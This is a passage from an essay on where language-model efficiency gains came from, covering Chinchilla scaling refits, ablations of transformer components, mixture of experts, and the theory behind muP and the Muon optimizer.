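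*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues, reconstructed part of the original data and disputed these intervals. The refitted constants, which Pearce and Song also used, imply an a of 0.51. For Gopher's compute budget, they give 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, nearly the same proportions as Chinchilla. The replication strengthened the rule by correcting one of the three estimates behind it.

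More recent work questions the formula itself. Adding the two terms assumes that extra data helps a large model exactly as much as a small one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this isn't quite true in two large sets of runs. They proposed

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

where k = 1 gives the Chinchilla formula and their fits gave 0.31 to 0.45. For given constants, k does not change the best split, but fitting the new formula changes the other constants. In one set of runs the best number of tokens per parameter fell as compute grew, and in the other it rose. At ten times the compute of the first set, the old and new formulas differ about tenfold in the ratio they recommend. On the original Chinchilla data, though, the new formula does no better than the old one.

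*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) found a similar sensitivity with a law that treats batch size and training steps separately. The law's recommended model sizes match those of a Chinchilla-type fit only over a fairly small range of compute. Twenty tokens per parameter is therefore a good approximation for particular data and training methods, but may not hold for others.

### A gain that grows with the budget

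The 3.7× that Gundlach and colleagues calculated for 2023 budgets is one point on a curve. With C as the compute spent under the Kaplan rule, their formula for the gain from switching rules is

gain = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738/C^0.248 + 20.3/C^0.0756)^6.512

The first term in the brackets is the loss due to model size and the second the loss due to limited data.

| Compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|
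| 10¹⁹ | 1.0× |
| 10²¹ | 1.8× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7× |
| 10²³ | 7.3× |
| 10²⁴ | 18× |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the Kaplan rule recommends about 23 tokens per parameter, which is close to the Chinchilla rule, so switching saves no compute. At larger budgets, the Kaplan rule trains the model on too little text. The loss due to limited data then falls with compute C only as C^(−0.076), while under the best split between parameters and data, the losses due to limited data and limited model size both fall as C^(−0.15).

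This differs from the move from LSTMs to transformers, where the fitted curves for the two architectures had different exponents. Here α and β are the same under both rules, and the gain grows with compute because the old split moves further from the best one. The gain passes 10× only a little above 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so it is below 10× for most models.

The slow start may explain why the correction took until 2022. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the error hardly mattered until training runs became huge, and that finding it required a very expensive set of runs. The first reason fits the table well, but the second holds only for the way DeepMind found the error. Porian and colleagues recovered the rule from experiments of at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each, though they already knew which answer to look for. The model size they predicted for Chinchilla's compute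 budget was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. One of their sets of runs, including the tuning it relied on, used about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of Gopher's compute budget.

The gain also depends on what developers were doing before the correction. Porian and colleagues say the Kaplan rule influenced the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. For GPT-3's training compute, the rule gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Most other large models of the period were also trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Developers seem to have accepted the general advice to build bigger models without following the rule's specific numbers.

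By the same formula, the best split would have saved a factor of 3.9 over Gopher as DeepMind trained it, compared with 14 over a model that followed the Kaplan rule exactly. For GPT-3 the factors are 3.0 and 11. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which recipe many developers used.

Using the refitted constants in the same calculation reduces the gain further, from 3.7× to 2.3× at the 2023 budget. The combined gain from LSTM to well-proportioned transformer stays the same, so the Chinchilla correction's log share falls from 16% to about 10% and the transformer's rises from 72% to 78%.

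Developers do not follow the Chinchilla rule exactly either. The rule minimises loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that many developers now train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends, because it will be cheaper to run.

### A law or a very large sweep

Byrnes treats the correction as ordinary tuning. He writes that everyone knew a transformer needs good settings, and that the settings in use were always roughly right except for this one mistake. On this reading, the 2022 study was a hyperparameter sweep (a trial of many settings to find the best) that corrected an earlier one.

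The test with Chinchilla is the best evidence against that reading. Chinchilla used about 190 times as much compute as the largest budget in the equal-compute experiments, 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A sweep can only pick the best of the settings already tried, and nobody had tried a model like Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted from a fitted trend that it would beat Gopher, and risked a very large training run on that prediction.

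But the Kaplan rule also came from planned experiments and fitted trends. Kaplan and colleagues compared their equations to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas without tracking its molecules, and hoped someone would find the deeper theory. They admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them.

They even noticed a contradiction. When they extended their trends far enough, the predicted loss fell below what such a small amount of text should allow. They estimated that the two would cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Gopher's budget was two thirds of that. They concluded that the laws must break down by then, but not that their split was wrong. They conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a model has learned everything reliable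 in its text.

Theory played a small part in the 2022 study. Hoffmann and colleagues based their loss formula on a standard way of dividing up prediction error, and they cite results for simpler cases that suggest an exponent of one half for both terms. Equal exponents imply that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so someone could have guessed the new rule from those results, but the team did not argue this way. Their fitted exponents were well below one half, and two of their three methods gave the same answer without using the formula.

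Derivations of the rule came later. Porian and colleagues cite two from 2024 that obtain a = 0.5 in simplified settings. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) predicts that both terms shrink with an exponent of one third, so parameters and tokens should again grow equally, and the loss above the floor should fall as C^(−1/6). The prediction agrees well with the Chinchilla data, but the number of tokens per parameter also depends on two coefficients.

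Researchers also didn't diagnose the old rule's faults until two years after the correction, and the explanation available in 2022 was mostly wrong. None of this later work contributed to the gain. The 2022 study is better described as systematic measurement than as search, because its prediction extended so far beyond the range of its experiments. Counting it as understanding too would change the total by 16 percentage points with the published constants and by about 10 with the refitted ones.

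## Small changes to the transformer chosen by ablation

A current transformer works much like the 2017 original, but engineers have replaced many of its smaller parts. Gundlach and colleagues built the early-style transformer in their reconstruction by undoing four of these changes, which affected the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Together with mixture of experts, the four changes account for the 12% of the log gain that did not come from the move from LSTMs to transformers or the Chinchilla correction. The people who proposed them gave reasons that varied widely in quality, and one gave no reason at all.

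### Gated activations

In the 2017 transformer, the feedforward network in each layer multiplies a token's list of numbers x by a weight matrix, sets negative results to zero (an activation function called ReLU) and multiplies by a second matrix. The version now in common use, SwiGLU, computes two products from x and multiplies them entry by entry:

output = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

Here W, V and W₂ are weight matrices, ⊗ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. One signal controls how much of another gets through, as in an LSTM.

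In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried eight designs for the transformer's feed-forward layer. The gated designs have three weight matrices instead of two, so he made their hidden layer a third narrower to keep the number of parameters and the amount of computation the same.

| Feedforward design | Gated | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Swish | No | 1.683 |
| GELU (another smooth curve) | No | 1.679 |
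| ReLU | No | 1.677 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 1.663 |
| No activation function | Yes | 1.648 |
| ReLU | Yes | 1.645 |
| Swish (SwiGLU) | Yes | 1.636 |
| GELU | Yes | 1.633 |

Every gated design, even the one with no activation function, beat every ungated one. Which gated design is best is much less clear. The top two differ by 0.003, less than the variation between repeated shorter runs. After further training on language tasks, the ReLU gate had the best average on one set of tests and SwiGLU had the best on another.

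Shazeer offered no explanation for these results, writing, "We attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces the idea of a gate back to the LSTM through a 2017 convolutional network whose designers wanted gradients to propagate better. The 2026 paper seeks an explanation in how gates affect optimization, but it appeared six years after Shazeer's choice and could not have guided it. Shazeer found SwiGLU by searching a short list of candidates, though analysis had helped put gates on that list.

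### Batch normalization and a wrong explanation

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, the rescaling method that ResNet used, in 2015 to reduce "internal covariate shift". While the early layers of a network learn, the distribution of inputs to the later layers keeps changing, and they thought this slowed training.

Batch normalization worked very well, but the original explanation, that it kept the distribution of each layer's inputs stable, did not hold up. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues brought the instability back by adding shifting random noise after the normalization layers, and the networks still trained about as well. They argued that normalization helps by making the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change.

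This case is hard to classify under any definition of understanding. The diagnosis came first and pointed to the method, but it was wrong. It might deserve some credit for drawing attention to the scale of the signals, though a stricter standard would give it none, since an engineer with a false theory depends on the experiment as much as one with no theory.

### RMS normalization and where to put it

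The 2017 transformer used layer normalization, which subtracts the mean from each of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. RMS normalization skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared value. This turns the same numbers into 0.46, 0.93 and 1.39.

Layer normalization reduced the number of training steps but made each step slower, which offset part of the benefit. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, Zhang and Sennrich (2019) argued that its subtraction of the mean does not reduce the variance of the signals or the gradients, and guessed that this step was unnecessary. Without it, a recurrent translation system scored 22.4 BLEU, compared with 22.6 for standard layer normalization, and took 25% less time. Across all their models, the change reduced running time by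 7% to 64%.

So the change came from a hypothesis about which part mattered, but the hypothesis didn't settle every detail. Zhang and Sennrich found by experiment that dividing by the vector's length, which differs from the root mean square only by a constant factor, lowered the score to 20.7, below the 21.7 of a system with no normalization. They suggested a reason afterwards.

Engineers also moved the normalization. With F as the attention or feedforward part of a layer, the two arrangements are

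2017: new x = Norm(x + F(x))

now: new x = x + F(Norm(x))

The original 2017 transformer has normalization on the main path, so the skip connection doesn't pass on an exact copy of its input. Kaiming He's team had found the same kind of flaw in ResNet in 2016, where an activation function sat on the main path, and fixed it by moving that function inside the block. Several groups moved the transformer's normalization inside the block in 2018 and 2019 because deeper models were hard to train.

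Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) later offered a theory of the new arrangement in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*. They calculated the expected gradients of a simplified transformer with random starting weights. With the 2017 arrangement, the gradients near the output are large, so a high learning rate at the start makes training unstable. This would explain why the early transformer needed a gradual warmup of the learning rate, without which a German-to-English translation system reached 8.45 BLEU instead of about 34. With normalization inside the block, the gradients are well behaved, and Xiong and colleagues correctly predicted that the warmup could be removed.

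Practice has not followed the prediction. Reflection's language model Beam has normalization inside its blocks but still uses 3,547 warmup steps (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) also reports later work that disputes the diagnosis. That work attributes unstable training to the 2017 arrangement's heavy reliance on the output of each block, which makes the whole network's output shift too much. The new placement was therefore partly a response to an observed fault, but it owes little to the theory now used to explain it.

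### Rotary position encoding and Potts's counterexample

Rotary position encoding has a much cleaner derivation. Attention compares a query at position m with a key at position n through their dot product. The designers required that position affect this product only through the distance m − n, and looked for a function that achieves this, according to the summary in *TransforMatcher* (Kim, Min and Cho, 2022).

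In two dimensions, the dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths and the angle between them. Rotating the vectors doesn't change their lengths. If the model rotates the query at position m by m × θ and the key at position n by n × θ, the angle between them changes by (m − n) × θ. With θ = 10°, positions 7 and 5 give a change of 20°, and so do positions 107 and 105. For longer vectors, the model splits the entries into pairs and rotates each pair separately.

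Potts's main counterexample to the bitter lesson is position encodings, where he credits the better schemes to "careful study of the Transformer and its learned representations". The derivation partly supports him, because the reason for the method came first and nearly determined its form. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) also presents the relative-distance requirement as the starting point. But neither account mentions anyone inspecting what a trained transformer had learned. The requirement came from earlier work on relative positions, which *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024) traces through a long list of papers. Jakob Uszkoreit and Ashish Vaswani, two designers of the original transformer, co-wrote one of those papers in 2018.

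The derivation also could not show that the requirement was a good one, so the designers had to test it. The results were positive but mixed. Their model beat BERT, an earlier transformer, by a clear margin on three of six language datasets.

Potts says the newer encodings helped make very long inputs possible. Beam accepts a million tokens, but it applies rotary encoding only in layers that attend to at most the last 512 tokens. The layers that attend to the whole input have no position encoding. To help with long inputs, Reflection also multiplies the attention scores by (1 + p/2048)^0.1, where p is the query's absolute position, so the model doesn't depend on distance alone. Rotary encoding deserves high credit for understanding because it came from a derivation, but it is weaker evidence that studying trained models helps.

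### What each component saves

The last of the four changes is to how the learning rate falls after warmup. The 2017 team kept it proportional to one over the square root of the number of steps. Many developers now lower it along half a cosine wave, which falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, reverted one component at a time, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They tried at least three learning rates for each version.

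| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each block instead of after | 1.87× |
| Rotary encoding instead of sines and cosines | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU | 1.17× |
| RMS instead of layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05× |

They also measured a 1.67× gain from switching the optimizer from plain gradient descent to AdamW. None of these gains reaches 2×. The schedule matters so little that whether it came from understanding or from trial and error hardly affects the overall split. The figure for rotary encoding probably depends on the length of the text, which was only 128 tokens here.

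The components' gains overlap a great deal. Multiplying the separate gains from the four changes since 2017 predicts a combined gain of 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×. Over the whole path from the LSTM, the predicted gain is 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

Both measured figures come from fitted curves. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training runs instead, the four changes gave 2.7× and the whole path from the LSTM gave 5.9×. On a logarithmic scale, the four changes account for 14% of the small-scale gain using the fitted curves and 56% using the individual runs. The individual runs may be more accurate here, because a modern transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the curves were fitted only to results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. If the 2.7× also held at 2023 budgets and the total stayed the same, the four changes' share of the full reconstruction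 would rise from about 4% to 12%.

Gundlach and colleagues treat this gain as constant because the old and new transformers have nearly identical exponents, 0.089 and 0.093. But by the formula for gains that change with scale, even this small difference would increase the advantage by about 10% for every tenfold increase in compute, or roughly 1.8-fold between 10¹⁶ FLOP and the 2023 budget. The small changes may therefore contribute somewhat more than estimated in the reconstruction, though still far less than the 352× gain from the transformer itself.

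### Good reasons that did not transfer

Many other changes to the transformer had equally plausible reasons behind them but failed. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reimplemented more than 40 published modifications in one codebase, with a baseline of 223 million parameters. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. The exceptions were mostly minor changes such as SwiGLU and RMS normalization, changes that added parameters or slowed the model, and methods developed in that same codebase.

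Theory motivated several of the changes that failed. Fixup, which rescales the starting weights to prevent vanishing and exploding gradients, raised the final loss from 1.838 to 2.067. Transparent attention, which adds connections to help gradients flow, raised it to 1.874. These comparisons are a little unfair, since the baseline already had skip connections and normalization to deal with the same problem. The Evolved Transformer, which a program designed by trying many variants, also had a higher loss than the baseline, at 1.863, although it used about 11% fewer operations.

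Narang and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, so some of the changes that failed might have succeeded with better tuning. To check this, they tried 25 more configurations of one of them, the Universal Transformer. Only 2 improved on their first result, and neither matched the baseline. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. SwiGLU's success is less independent than it looks, because Shazeer was a co-author and had tested it in the same codebase.

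*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with larger models. It tested 19 mostly newer modifications against a 1.2-billion-parameter baseline, using the average score on 12 language tests. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, only two were significantly better than the baseline. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, raised the average from 48.3% to 49.2%.

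Zhao and colleagues also found that loss can be a poor predictor of test scores. Replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut the average test score by 16 percentage points. An ablation that measures only loss, like those behind the gains above, would not have shown most of the damage.

For changes this small, having a reason to expect success thus seems to be a weak predictor of it. Understanding therefore deserves less credit even for the changes that worked, since researchers with comparable reasons were often wrong and only tests showed which changes helped.

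### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts may be much more valuable. An ordinary transformer uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many feedforward networks in each layer, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses 23 billion for each token, with 8 of 256 experts active in most layers.

Noam Shazeer and colleagues introduced the modern mixture-of-experts layer in 2017, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Switch Transformers later simplified it to one expert per token. The main idea follows from the fact that compute depends on the parameters each token uses, so a model can store more parameters with little extra compute. Researchers needed experiments to learn whether the extra parameters helped, how many experts to have and how to keep the router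 from overusing a few of them. In tests by Narang and colleagues, Switch had about five times the baseline's parameters, used 5% more operations and lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.758.

The 2× in the reconstruction is an approximate ceiling that Gundlach and colleagues drew from several studies, because such models are difficult to test at small scale. Later work suggests a much larger gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites one study that estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two don't agree well, because the gain grows with compute in both studies, yet the larger estimate is for a hundredth of the compute.

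If 7× replaces 2× at the 2023 budget, the total rises from 3,360× to about 11,800×. The log share of mixture of experts rises from 9% to 21%, ahead of the Chinchilla correction, and the transformer's falls from 72% to 63%. The change would also close about two thirds of the logarithmic gap to the 22,000× estimate. However, the newer estimates depend partly on better ways to choose the number and size of the experts, which many developers didn't have in 2023.

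### Ladders of model sizes

Developers now have systematic ways to test such changes. Reflection describes a "ladder" of models from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, below a target of 23 billion. Its engineers train the baseline at each size and fit a curve L = a × C^b + c, where L is the loss, C the compute and b is negative. For a proposed change that reaches loss L with compute C, they calculate

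compute efficiency = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

Reflection measures a change's compute-equivalent gain against the fitted curve. It accepts the change only if it reliably saves compute across the sizes tested and does not harm stability or later test results.

Reflection regards differences below 5% as noise, so it can't detect the smallest improvements one at a time, even though ten independent gains of 4% would multiply to 1.48×. Its engineers occasionally combine many proposals and train the next larger model with all of them, which also reveals overlap between their gains of the kind Gundlach and colleagues measured. The engineers found little signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters. The model in the component ablations was well over 100 times smaller than that, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on its exact gains.

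A ladder can test any proposal, whatever its source, and some of Beam's came from diagnosing problems. Reflection noticed extreme values after the attention step and suppressed them with a gate, which worked better than two alternatives it had tried. It also derived a correction for signals that grow with depth. If n blocks add independent outputs of equal size, the sum grows as √n, so after the 104 blocks in Beam's 52 layers the sum would be about ten times as large as a single output. Dividing by √n keeps the size constant.

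Such fixes mainly prevent failed runs. A change that saves no compute in a stable run has a compute-equivalent gain of 1, so it adds nothing to the log total, even if the full-sized model would have diverged without it. The formula for the share of understanding therefore probably undercounts diagnosis.

Outsiders can seldom check what a particular change contributed. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open models, whose developers had presented 73 features of architecture or training as new. Only 19 of these claims had a controlled comparison, with and without the feature. Another 20 had a comparison in which other things changed too, and 34 had none. Language models classified the claims, and no human has yet checked the results, so the counts are provisional. Developers may also run tests that they don't publish. None of the 26 reports from 2024 onwards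 mentions repeated training runs, so even with a controlled comparison, readers usually can't tell whether a gain of a few percent is real.

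## Width-scaling theory and the Muon optimizer

Maximal update parametrization (muP) and the Muon optimizer are probably the strongest recent candidates for gains that came from theory. Both have much more theory behind them than most of the small changes to the transformer. A series of papers on infinitely wide networks led to muP, which gives rules for setting the learning rates of models too large to tune directly. Muon, like any optimizer, is a rule for turning gradients into changes in the weights, and it builds on work about how to measure the size of a matrix.

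### Why the best learning rate depends on width

A network's width is the number of units in each layer. In a wider network, each unit adds up more inputs, so the same small change to every weight moves the unit's output further.

Take a tiny network with n hidden units and no activation function:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) × x

In the usual setup, each u starts with a size of about 1 and each v with a size of about 1/√n, so the initial output is about the same size at every width. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θu to each v and θv to each u, where θ depends on the error. The new output contains the term θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²)x, which is about nθx. One step therefore moves the output by roughly 256θx with 256 units and 8,192θx with 8,192 units.

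Lowering the learning rate of the whole network would prevent this, but a very wide transformer would then barely learn its embeddings. The output scores and attention scores blow up with width, while the embeddings change by the same amount at any width, so a rate low enough for the scores is too low for the embeddings.

muP therefore scales each type of layer separately, so that an update has about the same effect on the network's signals at every width. In the small example, it starts the v's at about 1/n, divides their learning rate by n and multiplies the u's rate by n. The term that grew as nθx is now about θx. For Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, the rules are as follows.

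| Weights | Starting variance, usual | Starting variance, muP | Learning rate, usual | Learning rate, muP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Constant | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | Constant | 1/n |
| Output | 1/n | 1/n² | Constant | 1/n |

Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. In a hidden layer of width n, the movements of a neuron's n incoming weights tend to line up with the layer's inputs, so their combined effect grows in proportion to n. Dividing the learning rate by n cancels this growth, so increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 means dividing the hidden layers' rate by 16.

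muP also changes attention, dividing the scores by d instead of √d. The 2017 argument for √d assumed that queries and keys are independent. That holds at the start, but training makes them correlated, and their dot product then grows in proportion to d.

### Tuning a large model through a small one

Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed muP in 2021 for plain gradient descent. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to Adam and used it to copy settings tuned on a small model to a large one.

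They illustrate why this should work using a sum of n random numbers, multiplied by a constant c that we want to tune. The sum typically grows as √n, so the best c shrinks as 1/√n. If the best c is 0.2 for n = 100, it is about 0.02 for n = 10,000. But if we write c as a/√n and tune a, the best value is about 2 for both values of n. muP does the same for learning rates. On a small image task, the best rate for an ordinary network shifted about tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192, but it stayed the same under muP.

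Their largest test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They shrank its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, tried random settings on this small model, and copied the best ones to the full model. The search used 7% as much compute as the full training run. The full model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with OpenAI's original settings, and performed about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 across a set of language tests. If both sizes trained on the same amount of text, that is a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.

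The comparison is flawed, though, because the rerun mistakenly used a different position scheme and the muP model trained at higher numerical precision after it kept diverging at the lower one. The original settings may also have been easy to beat. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that tuning only the learning rate in the GPT-3 recipe for a 100-million-parameter model could make training up to twice as fast. Much of the factor of 2 may therefore be what any good tuning would have gained, and muP's value is that it makes good tuning practical at a size where hardly anyone could run a sweep.

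A smaller translation experiment supports this more directly. With the same total compute, Yang and colleagues could try 5 settings on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. Over 25 repetitions, the median BLEU score was 35.00 for direct tuning and 35.33 for transfer through muP. Copying settings from the small model without muP made training diverge.

Researchers usually measure compute-equivalent gains by comparing final training runs, without counting the compute used for tuning. If they tune both the old and new methods at full size, as a careful ablation requires, the measurement misses most of muP's benefit.

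### The empirical alternative

Laboratories can also find learning rates by systematic measurement, running sweeps on small models and extrapolating to larger ones, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Wen and colleagues did the same and describe it as common practice for large models. The extrapolation can account for depth and the amount of data as well as width.

But a fitted line for the overall learning rate cannot correct the balance between layers. Yang and colleagues found that an ordinary transformer of width 8,192 did worse than its muP counterpart even after they tuned its learning rate. The experiment was small and used a small text dataset. A developer could also fit a separate line for each layer. If fitted rules perform nearly as well as muP in large models, theory deserves credit only for the remaining difference and for the sweeps it saves.

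### Extending the rules to depth

The 2022 theory covered only width. Yang and colleagues found that good settings often carried over to deeper models, but they had no derivation for this, and the transfer failed for transformers with the original placement of normalization. A 2023 extension, Depth-muP, covered networks with one layer per residual block, while a transformer's blocks have at least two. A later method, CompleteP, divides each block's output by a number proportional to the depth.

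Wong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness*, give a more general argument for this rule. If each of K blocks adds α times its output to the main path, a disturbance grows by a factor of at most 1 + Cα per block, where C measures how sensitive a block is to its input. Over the whole network the limit is

(1 + Cα)^K

With C = 1 and 128 blocks, α = 1 allows growth by a factor of up to 2¹²⁸, or more than 10³⁸, while α = 1/128 limits it to about 2.7. Hochreiter analyzed the same kind of product of factors, but without skip connections. They also bounded how quickly the gradient can change, because that rate limits how large the learning rate can safely be.

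In GPT-2 models with 2 to 128 layers, Muon's best learning rate was consistent across all depths under this rule. AdamW, the usual version of Adam, had a range of rates that worked well at every depth, but its best rate was lower in the deepest models. The theory gives a worst-case bound and doesn't guarantee that the best rate stays constant. Reflection assumed that blocks add independent outputs and derived a different correction, the square root of the number of blocks. Both derivations are sound under their assumptions, so developers still need experiments to choose between them.

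### Why copying settings works

Yang and colleagues pointed out a puzzle in their own method. Widening the small model must no longer change its best learning rate, but it must still lower the loss, or nobody would need the large model. Their theory implies that the best rate approaches a limit as width grows, but not that it gets there sooner than the loss does.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) gives a precise condition for learning-rate transfer to beat direct tuning in the long run. Suppose the gap between the loss of a model of width n and that of an infinitely wide one shrinks as n^(−p), and the error in its best learning rate shrinks as n^(−q). Near the best rate, a small error raises the loss in proportion to the error's square, so copying the rate adds about n^(−2q) to the loss. Transfer wins only if 2q is greater than p.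 With p = q = 1, making the model 16 times wider shrinks the loss gap 16-fold and the loss added by copying 256-fold.

muP does not guarantee that this condition holds. Ghosh and colleagues built an artificial problem in which the best learning rate shifted abruptly at width 8,192, so rates from smaller networks did poorly on larger ones.

Real language models seem to behave better, and Ghosh and colleagues offer a possible reason. They split each update into the few directions that lower the loss most and a remainder. In Llama-style transformers, the few strong directions lowered the loss by nearly the same amount at every width and accounted for most of the total reduction, so they largely determined the best learning rate. The remainder lowered the loss more as width increased. This explanation is still a conjecture, and with Muon the reduction in loss was spread over many more directions.

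muP meets both conditions for understanding because its derivation came before the method and specified how to scale each layer, although nobody could explain why it worked so well at modest widths.

### How Adam arose

Adam has a much less orderly history. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

weight ← weight − η × m/√v

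Here β₁ and β₂ control how slowly the averages change. A weight with a steady gradient of 100 and one with a steady gradient of 0.01 both move by about η per step. Without the averages, the ratio becomes g/√g², which is the sign of the gradient.

Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, trace this idea to RPROP, a 1993 method that also used the signs of gradients. In 2012 Tijmen Tieleman and Geoffrey Hinton adapted RPROP to training on small batches of examples as RMSprop, which Adam built on. Adam's inventors, Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, supported it with an analysis of convex problems, which have no separate valleys for training to get stuck in. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Bernstein and Newhouse argue that Adam's behaviour makes sense without that theory.

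Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent, 1.67× in the component ablations, seems to come more from successive improvements on a rule of thumb than from a derivation.

### From matrix norms to Muon

Bernstein and Newhouse were looking for a common principle behind several optimizers. Gradient descent makes the change that lowers the loss most for a step of a given size, but which change that is depends on the norm, the rule for measuring size.

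| Measure of a step's size | Best step | Related optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the sum of squares | Along the gradient | Plain gradient descent |
| Largest entry | Sign of each entry | Adam without averaging |
| Greatest stretch of any input (spectral norm) | Orthogonalized gradient | Shampoo without accumulation |

Adam treats a layer's weights as a list of separate numbers, but the layer uses them as a matrix. Any matrix G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe directions and the diagonal matrix Σ holds their strengths, called singular values. Orthogonalizing replaces G with UVᵀ, which gives every direction a strength of 1. If a gradient has strengths of 10 and 0.1, the weaker direction becomes 100 times larger relative to the stronger one.

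Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, came from convex optimization. Bernstein and Newhouse showed that, if Shampoo uses only the current gradient, it sets each of the gradient's singular values to 1, because it multiplies each value s by s^(−1/2) twice. They also proved, for a linear model with squared error, that the spectral norm of a step limits how far the loss after the step can exceed the estimate based on the gradient. This gives a reason to measure steps by their spectral norm, though only in a very simple case.

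They recommended computing UVᵀ with a Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications, and sent the paper to the programmer Keller Jordan. In late 2024 Jordan and several collaborators introduced Muon, which applies the iteration to a running average of the gradient:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Each round applies the same polynomial to every singular value. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71 over five rounds, and a value of 0.01 ends at 0.70. The resulting matrix is only approximately orthogonal, but directions that differed tenfold in strength are now nearly equal.

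Bernstein and Newhouse (2025), in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, say that Muon used their methods, and the sequence of events supports their claim. But David Carlson and colleagues had already used Muon's central idea, orthogonalizing gradients, in 2015. A 2022 method applied it to modern networks but performed worse than well-tuned gradient descent with momentum. That method averaged the gradients after orthogonalizing them, whereas Muon averages them first.

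### The speed competition

Many of these details came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which participants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Muon improved the record by 35% in October 2024, and seven different researchers set the next 12 records, all using Muon. The contest was a fairly strong test of Muon because a contestant could have taken the record by switching back to AdamW if a better-tuned version had been faster.

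The coefficients in the iteration came from tuning, which showed that singular values between about 0.7 and 1.3 did no harm. Experiments also favoured treating queries, keys and values as separate matrices and using Nesterov momentum. Embeddings and output weights worked better with AdamW. Theory gave a reason to treat the embeddings differently, but not the output weights.

Some of these refinements may be specific to the contest. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) found that Nesterov momentum did not help in NVIDIA's much larger models. Prime Intellect also reports that AI agents have beaten the human record on a version of the contest limited mainly to changes in the optimizer.

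### Random numbers in place of the theory

In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the exact singular values of the update matter. Muon makes them all equal. They built a deliberately absurd optimizer, Kaon, that replaces them with random noise, and it performed about as well as Muon on the NanoGPT task.

They also tried Freon, a family of optimizers that turns each singular value s of the gradient into s^(1 − 2c). Setting c = 0 gives the gradient itself, and c = 1/2 gives Muon. Values of c around 2/3 worked about as well as Muon, although c = 2/3 turns a singular value of 0.001 into 10 and leaves a singular value of 1 unchanged, so the weakest directions get the largest steps. No norm that depends only on singular values can justify reversing their order.

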